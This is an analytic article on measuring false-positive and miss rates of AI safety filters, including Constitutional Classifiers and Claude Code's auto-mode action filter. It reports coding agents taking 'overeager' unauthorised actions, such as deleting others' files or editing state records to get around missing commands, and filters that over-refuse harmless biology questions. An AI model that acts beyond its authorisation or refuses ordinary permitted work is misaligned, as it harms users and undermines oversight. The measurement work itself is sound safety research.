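To measure a filter's false-positive rate, a developer runs it on a random sample of real traffic and has reviewers read everything it flags. The reviewers can skip the unflagged items because harmful outputs are so rare that almost the whole sample is harmless. Suppose a filter flags 500 of 1,000,000 exchanges and the reviewers judge 410 of those to be harmless. The false-positive rate is then 410 divided by slightly under 1,000,000, or 0.041%, whether the sample contains 100 harmful exchanges or 1,000.

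Estimating a false-positive rate to within about 20% requires roughly 100 wrong flags. If the rate is 0.04%, the filter has to run on 250,000 exchanges to produce that many, but reviewers only have to read the 125 or so that it flags.

### Shadow deployment

The best way to collect the sample is usually shadow deployment, where the filter runs on live traffic and the system records its verdicts without acting on them. Users get their normal answers, so a bad filter doesn't inconvenience anyone, and reviewers can read each answer in full. A filter that acts on its verdicts often cuts an answer off partway, so reviewers have to guess at the rest.

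A shadow run can also expose a mistake that would repeat every day. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes an automatic check on the output of an AI agent in production. One rule looked for repeated boilerplate, a possible sign of fabricated content. On its first day in shadow mode, the rule fired on a star-rating field that about ten of the agent's sources shared. The developers fixed the rule the same day, and the check then ran for 26 days without firing. That result is still compatible with a false alarm on up to 13% of days.

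During shadow deployment, the new filter doesn't block anything, so the developer must keep an older filter running or accept some risk for a while. Shadow deployment also doesn't measure how users react to a live filter. Some rephrase their message and trigger the filter again, and others give up.

The system also has to log the verdicts. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an internal setting that disabled the blocking and the logging. A language model later searched the raw transcripts for Anthropic and flagged 1,197 as high risk. Of those, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who were presumably testing. A developer should leave its own teams' traffic out of a false-positive estimate, since it probably contains far more harmful material than customers' traffic does.

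### When the flag rate can stand in for the false-positive rate

Developers sometimes publish only the flag rate. Every flag is either a false positive or a caught harmful output. With f for the false-positive rate, r for recall and π for prevalence, as before:

flag rate = f(1 − π) + rπ

Take a flag rate of 0.05%, a prevalence of 0.01% and a recall of 90%. Caught harmful exchanges make up 0.009% of traffic, so the remaining 0.041% are false positives and about 18% of flags are right. The flag rate overstates the false-positive rate by a little over a fifth, which is close enough for many purposes. At a higher prevalence it is not close at all:

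| Prevalence | Share of flags that are right | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 1.8% | 0.049% |
| 0.01% | 18% | 0.041% |
| 0.03% | 54% | 0.023% |
| 0.05% | 90% | 0.005% |

The flag rate is 0.05% and recall is 90% in every row, but the false-positive rate varies tenfold.

The flag rate is a good substitute for the false-positive rate when it is much larger than the share of traffic that is harmful, because a filter can't catch more harmful exchanges than there are. If a filter flags 0.5% of traffic and only 0.01% is harmful, the false-positive rate must be at least 0.49%. When the flag rate and the harmful share are similar, someone has to review the flagged exchanges to determine how many are harmless.

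The flag rate is an upper limit on the false-positive rate for any filter that flags harmful exchanges more often than harmless ones. This is because the flag rate is a weighted average of f, the false-positive rate, and r, the rate at which the filter flags harmful exchanges.

### Anthropic's figures for Constitutional Classifiers

Constitutional Classifiers are filters that Anthropic trains on examples a language model generates from lists of permitted and prohibited content. Anthropic has published figures for two generations of these filters.

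*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that a first-generation prototype tuned for robustness refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat site. An improved version refused about 1.74%. Filters later trained against a narrower target, chemical weapons, raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 randomly chosen conversations from free and Pro (paying) users. The increase is a sensible measure because the model refuses some requests even without the filters.

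An increase of 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 conversations is 19 more refusals, net. If the filters caused 19 new refusals and none disappeared, the Wilson interval is about 0.24% to 0.59%. But a model doesn't always respond the same way to the same message, so the 19 could be, for example, 29 new refusals minus 10 that disappeared. In that case the interval widens to roughly 0.14% to 0.62%. Nearly all of the extra refusals were presumably false positives, since at a prevalence of 0.01% a sample of this size would contain 0.5 harmful conversations on average.

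*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a flag rate of 0.05% for the second generation, measured in shadow deployment on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. The paper defines this rate as "the proportion of queries refused". A filter in shadow mode doesn't refuse anything, so this must mean the queries it would have refused. According to a caption in the appendix, however, the rates come from the first week after deployment.

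*Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic's summary of the paper, describes the same figure as "a refusal rate of 0.05% on harmless queries". The paper reports no review of the flagged queries, so nobody outside the company can tell how many were harmless. The flag rate is an upper limit on how often the filter blocks harmless queries, so the summary's wording probably makes the filter look slightly worse than it is.

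The summary's other claim is more misleading. It calls 0.05% an 87% drop from the original system, which is the right arithmetic for a fall from 0.38%. But the earlier figure is an increase in refusals, measured on Claude.ai conversations, for filters that covered only chemical weapons. The later one is a share of queries, for a filter that covers biological, nuclear and radiological weapons too. Cunningham and colleagues give figures that are easier to compare, including one for their own version of the first-generation design:

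| System | Refusal rate on production traffic |
|---|---|
| First-generation design | 0.073% |
| One filter that reads request and answer together | 0.038% |
| Two-stage version of that filter | 0.036% |
| Final system | 0.050% |

On these numbers, the final system refuses about a third less often than the first-generation design but more often than either intermediate system. It takes much less compute to run than those two, and testers found fewer serious weaknesses in it per attempt.

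An earlier statement from Anthropic is consistent with the same table. When the company released Sonnet 4.5, CyberScoop quoted it as saying that false positives had fallen by a factor of ten since it first described them, and by a factor of two since it released Claude Opus 4 in May. A tenth of 0.38% is 0.038%, and half of 0.073% is about 0.037%. If the statement was based on those figures, most of the drop came before the new design, through retuning or a change in what the company counted.

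### Whose traffic is in the sample

A false-positive rate measured on traffic depends on who sent it. The 5,000 conversations in Sharma and colleagues' test came from free and Pro users of a chat site, so they are weak evidence about the rate for companies that use the model through its API. Such a company may send the same template a million times with small changes, and a filter that misjudges the template could be wrong each time.

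The false-positive rate depends heavily on subject matter. Sharma and colleagues also tested their filters on 1,000 chemistry-related queries from WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations. The model refused 3.6% of them, and the filters blocked another 3.4%, about nine times the average increase on Claude.ai. The false-positive rate was 1.5% on chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and 26% on those from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The team attributes the difference to the filters' limited understanding of complex technical content, and found that larger filters generally made fewer such mistakes.

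The overall false-positive rate can be low even when the rate for a small group is high. Suppose biologists send 0.5% of all harmless messages, and the filter wrongly flags 5% of theirs and 0.025% of everyone else's. The overall false-positive rate is then about 0.05%, and the biologists' rate is about 100 times higher.

How often Claude Fable 5's filters triggered depended heavily on what it was asked. At launch, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* reported that the filters triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, but that most requests about biology and chemistry would fall back to a weaker model. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from deeplearning.ai, outside testers found that the model fell back on roughly 8% of the tasks in Artificial Analysis's general index. It refused about 35% of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks for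 AI agents, and nearly 100% of the biology and cybersecurity questions from the testing firm Vals AI. These are flag rates, but ordinary exam and benchmark questions are mostly harmless, so the false-positive rate in biology and cybersecurity was probably very high when scored against harm.

A small unsigned test, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, supports the same conclusion. The filter blocked all 15 high-school biology questions, including one about natural selection in giraffes, and none of 45 questions in mathematics, philosophy and econometrics. Although the biology sample is very small, the Wilson interval for its block rate still starts at 80%. Anthropic later retrained the biology filter to block fewer everyday questions of this kind.

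The sample also changes as people react to the filter. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* advises against using Fable models for professional biology research and warns of high fallback rates in cybersecurity. If biologists follow this advice, the average false-positive rate falls even though the filter hasn't improved. Anthropic also gives verified security professionals access to models with less blocking, which removes some of the most affected users from the general traffic.

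Developers should sample each important group separately and publish a rate of wrong flags for each. Groups with high rates need only small samples. If the filter wrongly flags 5% of biologists' messages, a sample of 2,000 will contain about 100 wrong flags. Developers should do the same for languages. *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026), for example, reports refusals of harmless and harmful prompts separately on an Arabic test set.

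Comparisons between companies have the same problem, and the companies' policies also differ. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) reports that a filter for AI agents wrongly blocks less than 1% in production. The 1% limit is 20 times Anthropic's 0.05%, but this filter has a much broader task because it must also stop requests outside an agent's intended subject.

### Test sets of harmless but alarming prompts

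Researchers without access to traffic use test sets of prompts that look dangerous but aren't. The best known is XSTest, which has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones. A typical safe prompt uses a word such as "kill" to mean ending a computer process. Islam and colleagues report that their filter wrongly flagged 12 of the 250 safe prompts (4.8%, with an interval of about 3% to 8%). Another set, OR-Bench, has a subset of 913 harder prompts.

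Such sets help show whether a filter reacts to words instead of meaning. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) tested a filter on legitimate legal questions with alarming keywords, such as whether posting radical slogans abroad is a crime under a particular article of the law. The filter flagged 85 of the 238 questions (36%). From this result, a developer knows what kind of training examples to add. Developers can also use the sets to compare two versions of a filter on the same prompts.

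Test sets such as XSTest can't give a false-positive rate for real traffic, because their prompts were chosen to be difficult. If one exchange in 1,000 resembles an XSTest prompt and a filter wrongly flags 4.8% of those, these errors add only about 0.005 percentage points to its overall false-positive rate. The true proportion can only be found by examining the traffic. A good score on one set also doesn't guarantee good results on other subjects. A filter could make no errors on prompts containing "kill" and still block most harmless questions about viruses.

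The choice of prompt set can affect the measured rate more than the choice of filter. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tested several safeguards on two sets of harmless prompts. With one safeguard, an instruction that primes the model to refuse, the model didn't answer 39% of 100 prompts written to match harmful ones (interval 30% to 49%), compared with 86% of 400 prompts from OR-Bench (interval 82% to 89%).

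Even real conversations from another product don't predict a filter's refusal rate exactly. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of their first-generation design and their single filter so that each refused 0.1% of WildChat. On Anthropic's production traffic, the first-generation design refused 0.073% and the single filter 0.038%. When Sharma and colleagues set their thresholds, they allowed the filters to raise the false positive rate by up to 5 percentage points on OR-Bench but only 0.5 points on multi-turn WildChat conversations. The looser limit on OR-Bench seems sensible because that set is deliberately difficult.

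The published scores also depend on what counts as a refusal. Anyone who can run the filter directly can read its verdict, but many studies infer refusals from the model's reply:

- *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) compares the start of the reply with stock refusal phrases, and counts a match as a refusal whatever follows.
- *Safety for Whom?* (2026) has another model, WildGuard, judge the reply. If WildGuard's verdict lacks the expected wording, the reply counts as an answer, which can only lower the measured rate.
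- *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* (2026) uses a set called FalseReject, on which a safe partial answer counts as a success. On XSTest it counts a partial refusal of a safe prompt as an error.

That last paper also combines the results for XSTest's safe and unsafe prompts into a single error rate, weighted by the number of prompts. A model scores 5.6% if it refuses 10% of safe prompts and answers no unsafe ones, or if it refuses no safe prompts and answers 12.5% of unsafe ones. Measuring false positives therefore requires the error rate for the safe prompts alone.

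Most of these methods also count refusals by the model itself. In the study of layered safeguards, the model alone refused 8% of the 100 matched prompts. With a guard model in front of it, 26% got no answer, so the guard added 18 percentage points. The total matters to users, who don't care which component refused, but engineers working on the filter need the difference.

Small test sets built for one filter may also contain too few harmless cases to measure the false-positive rate precisely. Anthropic reported that a nuclear-weapons filter, tested on hundreds of synthetic cases, caught 94.8% of the harmful ones, classified 96.2% of all cases correctly, and produced no false positives. These figures imply that only about 27% of the cases were harmless. If there were 300 cases, about 80 were harmless, and the true false-positive rate on such cases could be as high as 4.5%.

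### Rates per message, per session and per user

If a filter wrongly flags a share f of harmless messages or actions, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false positive in a session of n is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

Anthropic's filter for coding agents wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions. At that rate, a session of 10 actions has a 4% chance of at least one false positive, a session of 100 has a 33% chance and a session of 500 has an 87% chance. The agent can usually find another way to do the task, so each mistake does little harm. If every flag ended the session, the same filter would be unusable for long tasks.

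However, errors usually cluster. The checks on Fable models cover everything the model reads, including files and search results. If a user switches back to Fable after a fallback, the original request may trigger the filter again because it is still part of the conversation. Clustering concentrates false positives in fewer sessions. At 0.4% per action, a 100-action session has 0.4 false positives on average, but if they come in groups of four, only about 10% of sessions have any.

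Without knowing how errors cluster, we can only say that between 0.4% and 40% of 100-action sessions contain at least one wrong flag. The rate is 0.4% if the filter wrongly flags every action in a few sessions, and 40% if no session has more than one wrong flag. A developer with session logs can count the affected sessions instead of using the formula.

The unit also matters when comparing published figures. Fable 5's figure of "less than 5% of sessions" looks 100 times worse than the second-generation Constitutional Classifiers' 0.05% of queries. If a Fable session contained 20 requests and flags were independent, 5% of sessions would correspond to about 0.26% of requests, roughly five times the classifiers' rate. Fable's filters also cover more subjects.

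False positives should also be measured per user, because the same people tend to trigger the filter repeatedly. Suppose 10,000 users send a million harmless messages in a month and the filter flags 1,000 of those messages. The flags could fall on 1,000 different people, once each, or on 20 virologists, 50 times each. The false-positive rate per message is 0.1% either way, but the share of users affected is 10% in the first case and 0.2% in the second. In the second case, the filter has probably made the product useless to all 20 virologists.

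## Measuring how many harmful outputs are missed

Misses are harder to count than false positives because they are scattered through traffic that nobody reviews. In the million-exchange example, reviewers can find all 5,000 false positives by reading the 5,090 flagged exchanges, but the 10 misses are among the 994,910 exchanges that the filter did not flag.

### Verification bias

A team that reviews only what its filter flags always measures a recall of 100%. In the example, the reviewers would find 90 harmful exchanges among those flagged and record no misses. They would get the same result if the filter had missed 10,000 harmful exchanges instead of 10.

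Medical researchers call this verification bias. Doctors rarely order a biopsy for a patient whose scan looks normal, so the cancers that the scan missed stay hidden. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an invented example with 500 patients:

| Scan | Patients | Biopsied | Cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 |
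| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 |

Among the patients who had a biopsy, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. But three quarters of the patients with abnormal scans had a biopsy, compared with only a tenth of those with normal scans. Begg and Greenes's correction scales up the number of cancers found in each group to estimate the total for the whole group, which gives about 67 cancers among patients with abnormal scans and 50 among those with normal scans. The scan's recall is then 67 ÷ 117, or 57%.

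The same correction works for a filter. If F exchanges are flagged and U are not, and reviewers find that a share a of the flagged ones they read and a share b of the unflagged ones they read are harmful, then

recall = Fa ÷ (Fa + Ub)

Because b is tiny and U is huge, a small change in b can change the corrected recall a lot. In the cancer example, if the 40 biopsies after normal scans had found one cancer instead of five, the corrected recall would be 87%, and if they had found none it would be 100%. Cronin and Vickers also looked at a real study of cervical cancer screening that found no false negatives and so reported a corrected recall of 100%. They calculated that a single false negative would have cut it to 70%.

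Researchers often overlook the bias. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found the bias in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals.

The correction also assumes that only the filter's result affected which conversations were reviewed. If reviewers open unflagged conversations when a user complains, their sample will contain too few misses involving malware, because a user who asked for malware and got it has no reason to complain. If they instead open the conversations of suspicious accounts, their sample will contain too many misses, and scaling up from it will overestimate the total.

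Economists study a related problem called selective labels, in which an earlier decision determines which outcomes can be observed. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) uses the example of bail, where courts learn whether a defendant fails to appear only if a judge released that defendant, and the judge may have relied on something that isn't in the records. For such cases, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives only a range of possible results. To get a single figure, it must assume that selection was random given the recorded data and that every kind of case had some chance of being selected. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that the second assumption is rarely reasonable, because decision makers always treat some kinds of case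 the same way. For a safety filter, the equivalent is an exchange with a score so low that no reviewer would ever open it.

Anthropic compared two ways to approve a coding agent's actions, using only sessions that its safety pipeline had already flagged. A model graded the harm in these sessions. Serious harm that the user hadn't asked for appeared in 2.4% of the flagged sessions that used the automatic filter and in 6.3% of those with manual approval. Neither figure includes harm that the pipeline missed. The comparison is fair if the pipeline misses harm equally often in both groups, but neither percentage is a rate for all sessions.

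### Random samples and the rule of three

Reviewing a random sample of unflagged exchanges removes the bias, but the sample has to be very large. Suppose reviewers read 2,000 exchanges and find nothing harmful. If a share p of unflagged exchanges is harmful, the chance of finding none is (1 − p)²⁰⁰⁰, which falls below 5% when p exceeds about 0.15%. By the rule of three, when a sample of n exchanges contains no harmful ones, the 95% upper confidence limit on the true rate is about 3/n.

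A rate of 0.15% among 994,910 exchanges would mean about 1,490 misses. The filter caught 90 harmful exchanges, so its recall could be as low as 90 ÷ (90 + 1,490), or about 6%. The 2,000 exchanges the reviewers have read show only that recall is between 6% and 100%.

The Wilson interval gives a slightly higher limit because its 95% confidence level allows for errors in both directions. *Architectural Obsolescence of Unhardened Agentic-AI Runtimes* (2026), for example, reports an upper limit of 0.0384% for a test with no errors in 10,000 trials, while the rule of three gives 0.03%.

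With 10 misses in the traffic, a sample of 2,000 has about a 2% chance of containing one. If it does, the estimate is about 500 misses and a recall of 15%. To establish that recall is at least 80%, reviewers would have to read about 133,000 unflagged exchanges without finding a miss. They would probably fail, because a sample of that size has roughly a 76% chance of including at least one of the 10.

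Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, point out that a platform can also estimate recall from prevalence, the share of posts that break its rules. Multiplying prevalence by the total number of posts gives the number of violations, and recall is the fraction of those that the platform acted on. Facebook has reported, for example, that about 2 in 1,000 posts contained hate speech. A platform with a million posts and that prevalence would have about 2,000 hate speech posts, so if it correctly removed 1,500, its recall would be about 75%. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy of their automated moderation, and Wei and colleagues argue that this should mean precision and recall. They also warn that the simplest way of estimating recall can be extremely expensive.

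At a prevalence of 0.2%, a random sample of 15,000 posts contains about 30 violations. Most safety filters need a larger sample because harmful exchanges are rarer. At a prevalence of 0.01%, the sample would need 300,000 exchanges to contain about 30 harmful ones, and even 30 would leave a wide interval around the estimated recall.

### Sampling by filter score

Reviewers can save effort by looking more often where misses are more likely. In stratified sampling, they divide the unflagged exchanges into bands by score, sample each band at its own rate, and scale the number of misses found in each sample up to the size of its band. As long as they sample every band, the estimated total is correct on average even if the scores are poor, although poor scores waste the reviewers' time.

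*An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) simulates the method. Drawing 60 items from each of 10 bands, instead of sampling at random, cut the spread of the recall estimate from 0.034 to 0.014 around a true value of 0.95. If that spread is a standard deviation, the random samples must have contained about 40 positive items each. A random sample of model outputs would usually contain none, so the method may not bring the same improvement there.

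Suppose that in the million-exchange example, 7 of the 10 misses are among the 5,000 unflagged exchanges closest to the threshold. Reviewers read all 5,000 and find the 7. They then read 3,000 of the remaining 989,910 and find no harmful ones. By the rule of three, up to 0.1% of the 989,910 could be harmful, or about 990 exchanges. Recall is therefore between 8% and 93%. The reviewers have found most of the misses, which helps engineers fix the filter, but they still can't say what share of harmful exchanges the filter catches.

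Importance sampling gives each exchange its own chance of selection and counts each miss found as 1 divided by that chance. *Calibrate-Extrapolate* (2024) notes that a plain random sample is already unbiased, and that oversampling by classifier score gives a tighter interval from the same number of labels. *Low-Shot Validation* (2021) applies the idea to rare categories with few labels. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) tests selection chances proportional to the score raised to a power. With a power of 0.5, an item that scores 0.0001 is selected a hundredth as often as one that scores 1; with a power of 0.25, a tenth as often.

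The choice matters because a single harmful exchange found among the low-scoring ones can change the recall estimate greatly. If that exchange had a 1 in 10,000 chance of selection, it stands for 10,000 misses and the estimate falls sharply, whereas recall looks excellent if the sample happens to include no such exchange. Low-scoring misses are also the ones developers most need to know about, since a successfully disguised harmful request gets a low score. It may help to define the bands with the scores of a different classifier, which a disguise aimed at the deployed filter is less likely to fool.

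### A second detector

A second classifier can also help estimate how many harmful exchanges there are in total. The method, capture-recapture, comes from wildlife studies, in which ecologists tag and release the animals they catch, then count how many tagged animals are in the next catch.

Suppose the filter finds 90 harmful exchanges and a second detector finds 80, after reviewers have thrown out the wrong flags from both. They have 72 in common. The filter therefore caught 72 of the second detector's 80 finds, or 90%. If the two work independently, 90% is also a fair estimate of the filter's recall on everything harmful, and the total is

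N = 90 × 80 ÷ 72 = 100

The two detectors together found 98 distinct harmful exchanges, so about two more went undetected. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) discusses the same calculation for two inspectors looking for product defects.

The method's weak point is its assumption that the two detectors find harmful exchanges independently. Detectors trained on similar data tend to catch and miss the same exchanges. Suppose there are still 100 harmful exchanges, of which the filter finds 90 and the second detector finds 80, but shared blind spots raise the overlap to 78. The estimated total falls to 92, and the filter's recall appears to be 78 ÷ 80, or 97.5%, although its true recall is still 90%. Together the detectors found 92 distinct exchanges, so the estimate implies that they missed almost none, when they actually missed 8.

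*On the estimation of population size* (2017) reports that overlapping lists of people in public health tend to be positively dependent, which makes the estimated population too small. Researchers can't detect the problem from the data because, as *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (2022) notes, nobody observes the people on neither list.

One response is to assume a limit on the dependence and report a range. *Dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys* (2020) does this for the number of people who inject drugs in Brussels, using three samples that may be dependent. With two detectors, we can measure dependence by an odds ratio φ, which is 1 if they are independent:

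exchanges caught by neither = φ × (caught only by the filter) × (caught only by the second detector) ÷ (caught by both)

With the overlap of 78, this is φ × 12 × 2 ÷ 78, or about 0.3φ. A developer who allowed for φ as high as 10 would still estimate recall at between 95% and 97.5%. The estimated recall falls to the true 90% only when φ is 26. Two filters that both fail on a particular cipher or language could easily have a φ that high.

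The second detector should therefore be as different from the filter as possible. A stronger language model is a common choice, though its own errors then affect the result. But if engineers build the second detector specifically to find what the filter misses, the overlap will be unusually small and the method will overestimate the total. Reviewers can check the independence assumption by sampling the exchanges that neither detector flagged, but this brings back the problem of the rule of three.

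Clustering is a less laborious way to look for harmful outputs that filters miss. An early example is Clio, which Anthropic described in 2024. It uses a language model to summarise conversations and group similar ones, so that analysts can examine a whole group that the filters let through. If one conversation in a group is harmful, the others are worth reading. This can uncover misses that scores would not have revealed, but it doesn't produce a miss rate, because analysts choose which groups to examine.

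### Test sets of known harmful cases

Developers can avoid searching for harmful outputs by starting with cases they already know to be harmful. These come from language models that write synthetic examples, red teams (testers who try to defeat the filter) and records of real incidents. A thousand such cases give a narrow confidence interval for the share the filter misses, but the interval applies only to that mix of cases.

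Suppose a filter catches 95% of plain harmful requests and 40% of disguised ones. On a test set with equal numbers of each, its recall is 67.5%. If only a tenth of real harmful requests are disguised, its recall on real traffic is 89.5%. A developer can reweight the test results to match real traffic, but only by knowing what share of real harmful requests are disguised, which requires finding the ones the filter missed. Publishing recall separately for each type of request at least lets readers apply their own assumptions about the mix.

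Each source of test cases is biased in its own way. Synthetic examples reflect what the model that generated them treats as harmful. Incident records include only what somebody noticed. If the incidents came to light because the filter being tested failed, it will necessarily miss many of them. If a filter or an attentive person stopped them, the measured miss rate will probably be too low.

The cases a red team finds depend on its skill and on what it tries. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Red-Teaming* that failed attacks provide no evidence about attacks that nobody attempted. They trained three toxicity classifiers and drew boxes around each classifier's internal representations of 10,000 harmful texts. They then proved that every set of boxes contained points that the classifier would pass as harmless, even though the classifiers scored well on ordinary tests.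 But they can't turn the points back into text, so some may not correspond to any real sentence, and some of the boxes were loose enough to include a lot of harmless material.

Red-team results also go out of date once the developer has learned from them. Apollo Research, a safety testing company, attacked Anthropic's coding-agent filter and shared its successful attacks. After Anthropic strengthened the filter, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% across those attacks and a second set that Anthropic never saw. The 7% figure probably makes the filter look slightly better than it is, because Anthropic had worked on some of the attacks it includes.

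### Claude Code's action filter

Anthropic's coding-agent filter runs in a Claude Code setting called auto mode. When Anthropic published its first results for the filter in March 2026, it used three test sets:

| Test set | Size | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions in employees' sessions | 10,000 | false positives | 0.4% |
| Real "overeager" actions | 52 | misses | 17% |
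| Synthetic attempts to leak data | 1,000 | misses | 5.7% |

An action is overeager if the agent is trying to help but goes beyond what the user authorised, for example by deleting something that seemed to be in the way.

The interval for the synthetic result (about 4.4% to 7.3%) is much narrower than the interval for the 17% result (9% to 30%), but the synthetic cases are easier to judge. An attempt to send a password to an outside server usually looks dangerous from the command alone. Whether deleting a branch is overeager depends on what the user agreed to. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the filter had recognised the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as consent. A user who asks the agent to clean up a code change hasn't agreed to overwrite the project's history. Pooling the two sets would give a miss rate of 6.3%, which mostly reflects how many synthetic cases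 Anthropic chose to generate.

The 52 cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards. The set therefore excludes dangerous actions that an employee approved without noticing and nobody caught later. There may be many of these, since users approve 93% of the agent's requests for permission, and most of the 1,053 testers in a later study approved a plainly dangerous command. If the filter tends to overlook the same routine-looking commands that people do, its true miss rate is higher than 17%.

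There are two other reasons to treat the figure cautiously. First, all the cases come from Anthropic's own staff, whose projects and habits differ from its customers'. Second, Anthropic tuned the filter's first stage on these cases and used them to compare designs, including whether the filter should see the agent's own prose. Filters usually do somewhat better on cases they were tuned on than on new ones.

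The published rate for the first stage alone, 6.6%, also doesn't match a whole number of misses out of 52. Three would be 5.8% and four would be 7.7%, so 6.6% is presumably an average over several runs. Anthropic doesn't give the results of the separate runs.

The results on the 10,000 ordinary actions don't show how many dangerous actions the filter misses. The filter blocked about 40 of the 10,000, and Anthropic doesn't report searching for dangerous actions among the roughly 9,960 that the filter allowed.

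People tend to leave out these qualifications when they repeat the number. In a later article, Anthropic wrote that auto mode catches "roughly 83%" of overeager behaviours before they run. That figure is the same 17% subtracted from 100, given without the sample size or how the cases were collected.

### A stress test with an 81% miss rate

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested the same filter independently and got a far worse result. They wrote 128 requests for four kinds of maintenance work and ran Claude Code on them in isolated environments. Some requests named an exact target, such as one particular job on a computing cluster. Others were vague, such as a remark that some stale jobs "could use attention". The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something:

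| Task | Unsafe, blocked | Unsafe, missed | Safe, blocked | Safe, allowed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel jobs | 15 | 17 | 6 | 51 | 53% |
| Delete stored files | 6 | 78 | 1 | 3 | 93% |
| Delete code branches | 5 | 17 | 2 | 8 | 77% |
| Restart services | 1 | 3 | 13 | 27 | 75% |
| All | 27 | 115 | 22 | 89 | 81% |

The interval for the overall miss rate is 74% to 87%, after adjusting for several actions coming from the same request. It doesn't overlap with the interval around Anthropic's 17%, so chance can't explain the difference. Ji and colleagues don't think the results contradict each other, and they seem right, because the scenarios, the scope of the test and the reference labels all differ.

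The scenarios were deliberately hard. Each environment contained targets the agent was allowed to change next to very similar ones it wasn't, such as a colleague's job with almost the same name. An agent that guesses the wrong target produces a command that looks entirely normal. Real sessions must contain some cases like this, but nobody knows how many, so the 81% can't be converted into a rate for ordinary use.

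The test also covered actions that the filter never examines. Auto mode allows edits to files inside the user's project without checking them, on the grounds that users can review and undo such edits. In the test, some of those files recorded the state of jobs and stored objects. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting an object, it often edited the record instead. Of the 93 file edits, 51 were unsafe, and all 51 count as misses. The filter examined the other 160 actions and missed 64 of the 91 unsafe ones, or 70%, which is the miss rate of the classifier itself. Including the file edits raises the rate to 115 of 142, or 81%, which better reflects the protection a user gets in these scenarios.

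Tasks that involve deleting stored files account for 78 of the 115 misses, and without them the miss rate would be 64%. Ji and colleagues could have reported a noticeably different overall miss rate by writing fewer requests of that kind.

A language model judge assigned the reference labels by applying fixed rules to each action, which allowed the agent to touch only targets with the right ticket number, owner and environment. A human checked 50 of the labels and agreed with 44, which the paper reports as a Cohen's kappa of 0.82. With only two labels, safe and unsafe, 88% agreement can't produce a kappa above about 0.76. The published value is consistent with a calculation over the table's four outcomes, which would also count agreement on whether the filter had blocked the action, even though the logs already record this. Reversing the six disputed labels would lower the miss rate only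 to 79.6%, but if the judge and the human disagreed at the same rate on all 253 actions, they would disagree on about 30 labels.

A bigger question is whether the filter had access to the rules. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) ran the same 128 tasks on newer versions of Claude Code and on two competitors, OpenAI's Codex and Qwen Code. Claude Code's filter missed 13 of 24 unauthorised actions, Codex's missed 78 of 84 and Qwen Code's missed 28 of 35. But 132 of the 143 unauthorised actions broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. For example, a user asked the agent to delete old files for a range of tickets. The labels allowed it to delete only the user's own files, but the request didn't mention that limit.

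Yang and colleagues then added the missing rules to the requests and resubmitted the same actions:

| Filter | Misses, original request | Misses, rules stated | False positives, original request | False positives, rules stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both kinds of error fell, which changing the threshold could not have done. Most of the original misses were therefore due to missing information. However, the added rules came directly from the reference answers, and real users won't write rules that complete.

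Anthropic's instructions to its own filter, however, treat whatever the agent chooses by itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. Their example is that a request to "clean up my branches" doesn't authorise deleting a batch of them. By that standard, approving the deletion of a colleague's files is a miss even if the user never said whose files to delete. Some of the test's false positives would also become correct blocks, because a vague request wouldn't authorise deleting the user's own branches either.

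Some misses remain even when the rules are clear. In one run, Codex's filter rated 76 of the 84 unauthorised actions as poorly authorised but still approved 16 of them, usually commenting that the action was small or reversible. Other misses occur because the filter lacks information. For example, a command to cancel a job may contain only an identifier, while the job's owner appears only in the output of an earlier command. Claude Code's filter doesn't receive such output, because Anthropic removes it to protect the filter from instructions planted by attackers. In a separate test using a common procedure, nine models missed 60% of unauthorised job cancellations when given the rules, and 4% when also given the earlier output.

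The newer Claude Code result, in which the filter missed 13 of 24 actions, is not clearly better than the one from the spring. Yang and colleagues counted only actions that reached the filter, so the comparable earlier figure is 70% rather than 81%, and 70% is inside the new result's interval of 35% to 72%. The filter's inconsistency adds to the uncertainty. When it judged the same 24 actions again on the original requests, it missed 10 in one run and 16 in another.

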